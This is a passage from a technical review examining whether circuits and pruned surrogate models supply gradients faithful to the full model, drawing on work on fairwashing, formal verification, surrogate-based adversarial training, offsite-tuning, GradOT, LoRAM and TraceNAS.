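Each faithfulness test measures the difference between the circuit's output and the model's at one prompt. Tokens are discrete, so the nearest other prompt is some distance away in embedding space, and the test doesn't cover the points in between. Testing a short step in one direction would estimate the gradient error along that direction only, and the embeddings of a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small have 15 × 768 = 11,520 dimensions.

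In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove that if the data lie on a smooth *d*-dimensional surface in a *D*-dimensional space, then for any classifier there is another that agrees with it everywhere on the surface but has a gradient close to any chosen target. This is possible because agreement on the surface fixes only the slopes along it, not the slopes that lead away from it. When the entries of the gradients are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared distance from the target is at most *d*/*D*.

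Their simplest example is a bank's rule for granting loans, which gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. Suppose tax is always 0.4 times income. Adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score changes no decision, because the term in brackets is zero for every real customer. But the gradient with respect to gender, income and tax changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), so gender appears not to matter.

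Prompts are separate points rather than a surface, so a function could match the model's outputs on every possible prompt and still have any gradient with respect to the embeddings. But a circuit isn't an arbitrary function. It has the model's own weights, so its gradients may be much better than the worst case the theorem allows. The theorem shows only that matching outputs can't establish this.

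For small networks, it is possible to check a circuit on every input near a test input. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place a copy of the circuit beside the full model and give both the same input. They then use a verification program to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance within a given distance of the test inputs. They compared circuits found this way with circuits from the same greedy search when it checked only sampled inputs. The networks classify images, and the circuits consist of neurons in the handwritten-digit task and image filters in the other tasks.

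| Task | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the neighbourhood | Size, sampled | Size, verified | Search time, sampled | Search time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Aircraft position (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

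Most of the sampled circuits failed, but adding about one to three components was typically enough to get a circuit that held throughout. The proof gives ε and *r* but not *K*, so it doesn't guarantee matching gradients by itself. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Gradients for inputs, activations and weights

The error in a circuit's gradient depends on which variable the gradient is taken with respect to. If it is the input, missing paths and shifted slopes anywhere in the model can cause error. If it is the activations at a later layer, only missing paths between that layer and the output matter, but earlier ablations can still shift the slopes because they change the activations that reach that layer. A component dropped from the circuit has no activation in the smaller network, so it has no gradient there.

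A circuit can match the full model's outputs and still give different gradients for its weights. The gradient for a weight is the activation entering it times the gradient at its output. Removing components before the weight can change the activation, and removing components after it can change the gradient at its output.

For dropped weights, a circuit has no gradient at all. Treating the missing gradients as zero is sometimes harmless and sometimes not. Write the earlier example as

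*y* = *x* + *b*(*c* − *x*²)

with *b* and *c* both equal to 1. On the data, the gradient for *b* is *c* − *x*² = 0, so the circuit loses nothing by leaving it out. The gradient for *c* is *b* = 1. Training the full model would change *c* at once, but training with the circuit's gradients would never touch it.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* avoids this problem because it uses its pruned copy only to search for attacks, and trains the full model.

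### Responses to interventions

If a circuit responded to every small change in an activation as the model does, its gradient with respect to that activation would also match the model's. Most interventions make large changes, and matching the model's responses to those is weaker evidence that the gradients match. In the example with 1 − *x*², changing *x* from −1 to 1 raises both the model's and the circuit's output by 2, but changing *x* from 1 to 1.1 lowers the model's output by 0.11 and raises the circuit's by 0.1.

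Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether the edges that matter in a circuit also matter in the full model. They took four circuits Edge Pruning found in GPT-2 small, one for each of their tasks, and removed each circuit edge in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Each time, they measured the KL divergence from the intact model's output. Every edge important in the model was also important in the circuit, and the two sets of measurements were almost proportional.

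However, removing some edges had no effect on the full model but changed the circuit's output by a small yet noticeable amount. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the circuit may lack backup components, or that the full model can repair itself while the circuit can't. A circuit that includes only one branch of an OR gate would behave this way.

These results are encouraging, but the test covers only edges in the circuit, so it can't detect an important edge that the search left out. KL divergence also doesn't show which way the output moved, so removing an edge could push the model towards "Mary" and the circuit towards "John" and still give similar values. Finally, removing an edge replaces its activation with a corrupted one, which is often a large change, while a gradient describes the effect of very small changes.

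Unruly Abstractions also tested changes outside the circuit, in a series of posts on LessWrong. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* describes a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and is small enough to test every possible subcircuit. Several subcircuits were right on all four inputs, and adding noise or scaling up the inputs did not settle which of the best two was closer to the full network. When the author trained the network without noise, the leading subcircuits agreed on the four inputs but behaved very differently on other inputs.

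The author then changed the values of single neurons and compared the effects on the full network and the subcircuits.

| Neuron changed | Value within its normal range | Value far outside its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| In the subcircuit | Both respond much as the full network does, number 34 slightly more closely | Most subcircuits pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | Little effect on the full network, so both pass | Every subcircuit fails |

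Passing the tests that set extreme values inside a subcircuit is weak evidence that it matches the full network. The neurons use the tanh function, which is nearly flat for large inputs, so the full network and the subcircuits probably all ended up in the same flat region. Their gradients could still differ for inputs in the normal range.

The failures outside the subcircuit matter more for a surrogate. The dropped neurons had little influence in normal use, but pushing them far enough changed the full network's output in ways the subcircuit could not reproduce. An attack that alters the residual stream can have a similar effect, because the altered stream also feeds the components that the circuit lacks. A test on normal activations therefore guarantees less as the optimiser makes larger changes.

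*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* swapped activations between runs on different inputs, sometimes for the whole subcircuit and sometimes for everything outside it. These tests favoured subcircuit 34 more clearly, mainly because of the swaps outside the subcircuit. But subcircuit 34 specifies only which neurons to keep, and the versions of it with different edges all got the same scores, so these interventions could not determine which connections a circuit should have, even in a network with four hidden neurons.

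A replacement model may also have no counterpart to the activation someone wants to change, as with the merged Copenhagen features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) confirms that cross-layer transcoders can merge steps in this way, using a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known.

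## Experiments with gradients from reduced models

A reduced model can produce the right outputs and still have an inaccurate gradient, but an optimiser may not need an exact one. Few researchers have tested how much error it can tolerate. The most direct test comes from adversarial training, where a pruned copy of a classifier supplies gradients with respect to activations. Other evidence comes from fine-tuning part of a reduced model and moving the trained weights into the full one.

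### Adversarial training with a pruned copy

Every step of adversarial training begins with a search for a change that misleads the classifier. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* searches for changes to the hidden states (the residual stream at one layer) because, unlike words, they can be adjusted along a gradient. With the usual eight search steps, the search takes about two-thirds of the training computation.

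The classifiers are language models with a two-way output attached to the last token. The team first fine-tuned them on one of three tasks: judging film reviews (IMDB), detecting spam (EnronSpam), or an artificial task called PasswordMatch. One step of adversarial training then goes as follows:

1. Run the full model on a batch of texts, and record its loss and its hidden states at the attack layer. For Pythia-1.4B on IMDB this is layer 4.
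2. Add a small starting perturbation to the hidden states at the last 20 positions.
3. Run the surrogate with the perturbed hidden states and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to them.
4. Move every perturbed entry a fixed distance up or down, according to the sign of its gradient. If the perturbation now exceeds a set limit, pull it back to the limit.
5. Do steps 3 and 4 eight times in all.
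6. Put the final perturbed hidden states into the full model, add the resulting loss to the loss from step 1, and use the sum to update the defence.

The defence uses representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which trains a small correction to the hidden states at one layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the correction has 0.02% as many parameters as the model, whose own weights stay frozen. The full model provides the gradient for each update to the correction. The update is therefore correct for the attack being trained against, though a poor surrogate can waste a training step by producing a weak attack.

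This design also limits the effect of the surrogate's errors in two other ways. Each search starts from the full model's hidden states, so neurons missing before the attack layer can't distort the gradient. Step 4 uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so errors in their size have no effect. Suppose the full model's gradient is (3, −0.1, 2) and the surrogate's is (1, 0.2, 2.5). With a step of η, following the full model's signs raises the full model's loss by about 5.1η. Following the surrogate's signs raises it by about 4.9η, because only the smallest entry has the wrong sign.

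### Choosing which neurons to keep

The surrogate keeps every attention head and loses only MLP neurons. To choose them, the team gives neuron *j* in layer *l* a score called ActGrad:

score(*l*, *j*) = Σ |*a* · ∂*L*/∂*a*|, summed over the tokens of a small set of clean training texts

Here *a* is the neuron's activation and *L* is the loss. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were zero. On a single token, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of −1 scores 0.5. Taking absolute values before summing over tokens stops effects on different tokens from cancelling. The team ranks the neurons of all layers in a single list and removes the lowest-scoring ones.

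This is much like EAP, with zero in place of the corrupted activation and neurons in place of edges. Like EAP, it would miss the component 1 − *x*² in the earlier counterexample, because a neuron that is inactive on the sample texts scores zero.

The paper supports the score with a theorem about a single search step. Take some perturbed hidden states and move them once by the signs of the full model's gradient and once by the signs of the surrogate's. Let *Gₛ* be the amount by which the surrogate's move raises the full model's loss less than the other move does, at search step *s*. Over *K* steps, with high probability,

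Σ *Gₛ* ≤ *C* η Σ *Mₛ* + smaller terms

where *C* is a constant and *Mₛ* is the square root of the sum of (*a* · ∂*L*/∂*a*)² over the removed neurons. Removing the neurons with the smallest products therefore keeps the limit low. Random removal of a quarter of the neurons removes a quarter of the total sum of squares on average, so *Mₛ* is typically about half of what it would be with every neuron gone.

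The proof bounds the difference between the two gradients, but its assumptions remove most of the difficulty. It accounts for the paths lost with the removed neurons, but assumes that the surrogate's gradient at each remaining neuron equals the full model's. It also covers only the MLP neurons at the attack layer, although the surrogate is missing neurons throughout the model.

The proof also requires every removed neuron to have an activation of size at least *m*₀, which excludes the counterexample. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, and some of the removed ones are probably almost inactive, so *m*₀ would have to be very small. Because *C* grows in proportion to 1/*m*₀, the limit would then be too loose to be useful. The theorem also adds up losses from single steps that start at the same point, so it doesn't compare where two complete searches would end. It gives a reason to prefer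 ActGrad over random selection, but it can't be used to predict how much pruning the search will tolerate.

### How much pruning the search tolerates

The team tested this by training Pythia-1.4B with surrogates of different sizes and then attacking the full, defended model on 100 texts. The test attack adds ten tokens to the end of a text. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of texts that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Without a defence, the rate is 0.97 on IMDB and 0.96 on EnronSpam.

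| MLP neurons removed from the surrogate | IMDB | EnronSpam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.95 | not reported |

On IMDB, removing a quarter of the neurons reduced computation by about a fifth. The rise from 0.26 to 0.33 is a difference of seven texts out of 100 and could easily be due to chance. With half of the neurons removed, the training gave almost no protection.

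The trained models were still 94% to 97% accurate on ordinary reviews at the first three levels of pruning. These figures are for the full model, not the surrogate, so the 97% at 50% pruning is no evidence that the surrogate itself could still classify reviews.

Which neurons the surrogate keeps matters more than how many. With 25% of neurons removed, the attack success rate was 0.33 for ActGrad, 0.95 for random selection and 0.97 for ActDiff, which keeps the neurons whose average activation differs most in size between positive and negative reviews. These neurons help distinguish the classes, but they evidently don't preserve the gradient that the search needs.

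Part of the difference may come from which layers the neurons are in. ActGrad removes mostly late-layer neurons and keeps more of the early and middle ones, while ActDiff keeps relatively more of the late ones. The comparison did not include a random selection with the same number of neurons in each layer as ActGrad's, which would show whether the choice of individual neurons matters or only how many are kept in each layer.

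On EnronSpam, the pruned surrogate unexpectedly gave a more robust model than the full one did. The paper suggests that pruning removed irrelevant neurons and left a cleaner search direction. Another explanation is that the test measures more than gradient agreement, because the search perturbs hidden states while the test attack adds tokens. The perturbation that raises the loss most efficiently may therefore not be the best preparation for the test.

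The PasswordMatch results support this explanation. Ordinary latent adversarial training, which uses the full model's gradients and trains all its weights, left the attack success rate at 0.88. The rate was 0.52 with the surrogate method and 0.04 with a method that trains on real token attacks. Agreement with the full model's gradients can't explain why a surrogate would work better than those gradients themselves.

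On IMDB, ordinary latent adversarial training protected all three models better than the surrogate method did.

| Model | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, surrogate method | Reduction in estimated computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.14 | 0.33 | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 0.15 | 16% |

The surrogate causes only part of these differences, because the method also replaces full training with the small ReFT correction. On Pythia-1.4B, ReFT with an unpruned search gave 0.26, so switching to ReFT seems to reduce robustness more than using the surrogate does. The method can also save less time than estimated. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the measured time per step fell by only 12.7%.

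All of this evidence comes from classifiers, and mostly from attacks at the end of the text. The experiments have not yet covered models that generate text, or attacks designed around this particular defence. The successful surrogate keeps about five sixths of the parameters, so it is far from a minimal circuit. Transfer nearly disappeared when half of the neurons were removed, so a circuit with a few per cent of the model's components would probably fail as a surrogate unless further training repaired its gradients.

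### Training the ends of a shortened model

Adversarial search uses gradients with respect to activations for only a few steps, while fine-tuning uses gradients with respect to weights over many updates, during which errors can build up. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) showed that a much-reduced model can still supply useful gradients for fine-tuning.

Offsite-tuning is meant for cases where the owner of a model and the owner of some training data may not want to share them with each other. The model's owner sends out the first two and last two layers together with an "emulator", a compressed version of the layers between them. The data's owner trains the outer layers and leaves the emulator frozen. The model's owner then puts the trained layers back into the full model. For the language model OPT-1.3B, the emulator consists of 8 of the 20 middle layers, evenly spaced.

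The last two layers come after the emulator, so all their paths to the output are intact. Their gradients are wrong only because the emulator feeds them activations that differ from the full model's. The gradient for the first two layers has to pass back through the emulator, so it has errors from missing paths as well as from slopes that shift with the activations. Xiao and colleagues found that training layers at both ends worked better than training only the last few, which suggests that the gradient through the emulator is useful despite these errors.

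To improve the emulator, they used distillation. They trained it on text from the original training data to give the same output as the layers it replaced, with the squared difference as the loss. The training requires a lot of computation and matches only outputs, not gradients.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, avoid the distillation and choose the compression by its effect on gradients. Suppose compression changes a weight matrix by δ. By a first-order Taylor estimate, its gradient changes by *H*δ, where *H* contains the second derivatives of the loss. GradOT looks for the compression with the lowest score:

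score(δ) = ‖*H*δ‖₁ − λ(*g* · δ)

The first term adds up the absolute changes in the gradient. A large change to one weight can shift the gradient less than a small change to another. For example, changing a weight by 1 shifts its gradient by 0.1 if its second derivative is 0.1, while changing a weight by 0.1 shifts its gradient by 0.5 if its second derivative is 5. The second term, where *g* is the gradient, rewards compression that raises the loss, because the model's owner wants the emulator to be of little use by itself. Someone who only wanted to get gradients with less compute could leave this term out.

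The table gives average accuracy on eight question-answering benchmarks for OPT-1.3B. The full model scores 42.5% before fine-tuning and 49.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Emulator | Emulator before training | Emulator with trained outer layers | Full model with the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers dropped | 28.2% | 43.2% | 46.5% |
| Layers dropped, then distilled | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
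| GradOT | 27.3% | 45.0% | 49.8% |

Before training, GradOT's emulator is the worst of the three at answering questions, yet the layers trained with it work best in the full model. A reduced model can therefore give useful gradients without matching the full model's outputs. The averages depend heavily on one benchmark, WebQuestions, which accounts for nearly half of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. GradOT scored 29.2% on WebQuestions, ordinary fine-tuning 31.2%, and plain layer-dropping 21.4%.

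GradOT's score is only a rough guide here because it estimates how compressing a matrix changes its own gradient, while training uses the gradients of the outer layers. The Taylor estimate also assumes small changes, but compression removes 40% of the middle layers' parameters.

The score helped modestly in tests. When Yao and colleagues chose MLP neurons without it, accuracy in the full model fell by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points on three benchmarks. When they compressed the attention matrices without it, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on one benchmark, hardly changed on another and rose by 1.3 points on the third. For ActGrad, by contrast, whether the defence worked at all depended on the choice of neurons.

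### Training on a heavily pruned model

LoRAM, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Train Small, Infer Large*, introduced to save memory, removes far more of the model. Fine-tuning with an ordinary LoRA adapter trains few parameters but still has to hold the whole model in memory. LoRAM trains the adapter on a pruned model and then uses it with the full one:

1. Prune the model and, optionally, store its remaining weights with fewer bits.
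2. Train a LoRA adapter on the pruned model.
3. Enlarge the adapter to fit the full model, filling the places that belong to removed weights with zeros.
4. Add the enlarged adapter to the full model's weights.

In step 3, called recovery, the weights missing during training keep their original values and still contribute to the answers. The adapter changes only the weights that were present. This treats the gradients of the missing weights as zero, which is harmless only if the task doesn't require changing those weights.

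At high levels of pruning, the pruned and full models differ so much that the adapter no longer works well with the full one. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the pruned model to predict ordinary text before the fine-tuning, a step they call alignment. This takes about 105 million tokens, far fewer than pretraining, and the model's publisher could do it once for all users. In tests on LLaMA-2-13B, leaving out either recovery or alignment made predictions on held-out text worse with all four pruning methods.

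For LLaMA-2-70B, pruning and 4-bit storage together made the weights 12.84 times smaller. The 4-bit storage alone made them about four times smaller, so the pruned model kept roughly a third of the parameters. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after fine-tuning on the OpenHermes dataset.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, not fine-tuned | 52.0% |
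| LLaMA-2-13B, ordinary LoRA | 36.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, LoRAM with random pruning | 57.6% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, LoRAM with pruning by importance | 57.2% |

The gradients from a third of the model were good enough to improve the full model. They were not as good as the full model's own gradients, since the perplexity of LoRAM's models on held-out text was between that of a smaller model and that of a model of the same size, both trained with ordinary LoRA. On common-sense questions, the best LoRAM version raised average accuracy only from 68.7% to 69.1%.

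Random pruning did as well as careful pruning on GSM8K, although it gave higher perplexity in the 70B model. In the adversarial-training experiment, randomly removing only a quarter of the MLP neurons made the gradients almost useless. The difference is probably due to alignment, training that lets the remaining weights adjust to the loss of the others, which the ActGrad surrogate did not have. The tasks are also very different, so a fair test would align a surrogate before using it for adversarial search.

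### Measuring gradient agreement directly

These experiments all judge a reduced model's gradients by how well the full model performs after training. *TraceNAS* (Malettira, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the gradients themselves in order to find, without training every candidate, the pruned model that will recover best after further training.

They run the full model and each candidate on the same sample of text and compute the gradients for small LoRA adapters attached to the weight matrices, which takes much less memory than storing gradients for the weights. For each attention or MLP block *l*, they calculate the Pearson correlation *ρₗ* between the candidate's gradient and the full model's. The total score is

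Φ = Σ *rₗ* *ρₗ*

where *rₗ* is the share of the block that the candidate keeps. If one block keeps 80% of its parameters and has a correlation of 0.9, while another keeps 30% and has a correlation of 0.5, they contribute 0.72 and 0.15.

Pearson correlation ignores the gradient's size. If the full model's gradient in a block is (1, 2, 3) and the candidate's is (10, 20, 30), the correlation is 1. Pearson correlation also subtracts each gradient's average, so (11, 12, 13) would also get a correlation of 1, although it points in a slightly different direction. This may not matter for choosing a model to retrain. A surrogate whose gradients go straight to an optimiser needs a stricter measure, unless the optimiser uses only part of the gradient information, as the sign-based search does.

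The researchers tested Φ on 70 pruned models by ranking them before fine-tuning and comparing that order with their average accuracy afterwards.

| Measure used for ranking | Rank correlation with later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Φ | 0.94 |
| Size of the candidate's own gradient (GradNorm) | 0.93 |
| The same sum with cosine similarity | 0.91 |
| Correlations without the weights *rₗ* | 0.77 |
| Number of parameters | 0.66 |
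| The same sum with dot products | 0.58 |

Gradient agreement predicts recovery well, but GradNorm does almost as well without using the full model's gradient. The result is therefore weak evidence that agreement itself makes a model recover. Φ was also much less accurate for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where its rank correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.88 for another measure, PrunerZero.

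In the main experiment, the search examined 1,500 candidates and reduced Llama-2-7B to 2.7 billion parameters. After training on 20 billion more tokens, the chosen model averaged 62.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 70.2% for the original. A 3.4-billion-parameter model pruned equally in every layer averaged 57.3%.

Malettira and colleagues never use a pruned model's gradients to change the full model. Their work bears on surrogates because it compares the two models' gradients, which takes only 65,536 tokens of text per candidate. The same comparison could have shown how far the ActGrad surrogate's gradient departed from the full model's at each level of pruning.

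### Updating only the circuit's weights

Some fine-tuning methods use a circuit only to choose which weights to update. They run the full model forwards and backwards rather than a surrogate, so the gradients are exact but the savings in computation are limited. Computing the weights' gradients takes about a third of the total computation, and restricting updates to a small circuit can save most of that third. It saves less if the program computes all the gradients and then discards some.

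The usual motive is to change one behaviour without disturbing others. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) tried this for classifying text as positive or negative. They started from Indonesian and adapted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to four related languages, including Javanese and Acehnese, using 25 to 100 examples per language.

They found the circuits with a version of CD-T that needs no corrupted prompts. Its baseline is each head's average over equal numbers of texts from each class, and it counts a head's contribution as positive only if that contribution favours the correct answer. The circuits had an average of 63 of the model's 512 heads. They trained only these heads and the normalising steps, which together make up 2.4% of the parameters.

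For comparison, the team trained equal numbers of heads from outside the circuit. The table shows how each group of heads affects accuracy on Indonesian text before the adaptation. Accuracy kept is the share of the full model's accuracy that remains when only those heads work normally, and accuracy lost is the share that disappears when the team removes them.

| Heads | Accuracy kept | Accuracy lost |
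|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 81.0% | 52.8% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 43.0% | 14.1% |
| Heads with scores near zero | 41.2% | 1.8% |
| Heads that most oppose the right answer | 39.1% | 3.9% |

The circuit clearly matters more for the task than the other groups. But updating heads outside the circuit also improved accuracy in the new languages, sometimes as much as updating the circuit did. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that training can recruit heads that previously had little to do with the task. So learning a related task doesn't necessarily require changing the heads the model uses for the original one.

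The circuit's advantage was clearer for retaining existing abilities. Updating it preserved performance in Indonesian and on related tasks most consistently, and tests of logical inference in other languages also supported the result for the original language. All the groups used exact gradients, so this advantage comes from the choice of weights and is not evidence about the quality of a circuit's own gradients.

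Seth and colleagues' toolkit includes circuit-restricted training, which converts the highest-scoring heads and MLP units into a list of weights that the user can train directly or through LoRA adapters. The result is meant to be compared with training a random selection of the same size and with training the whole model, keeping other settings identical. The random selection is needed because training fewer weights can by itself limit how much a model forgets, and so could explain an improvement.

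The toolkit can also use a circuit to repair a pruned model. It adds LoRA adapters only to the modules with high circuit scores, on the assumption that these are the best places to recover lost performance. Other heads were recruited in the language experiments, which is a reason to test that assumption by comparing these adapters with ones placed at random.
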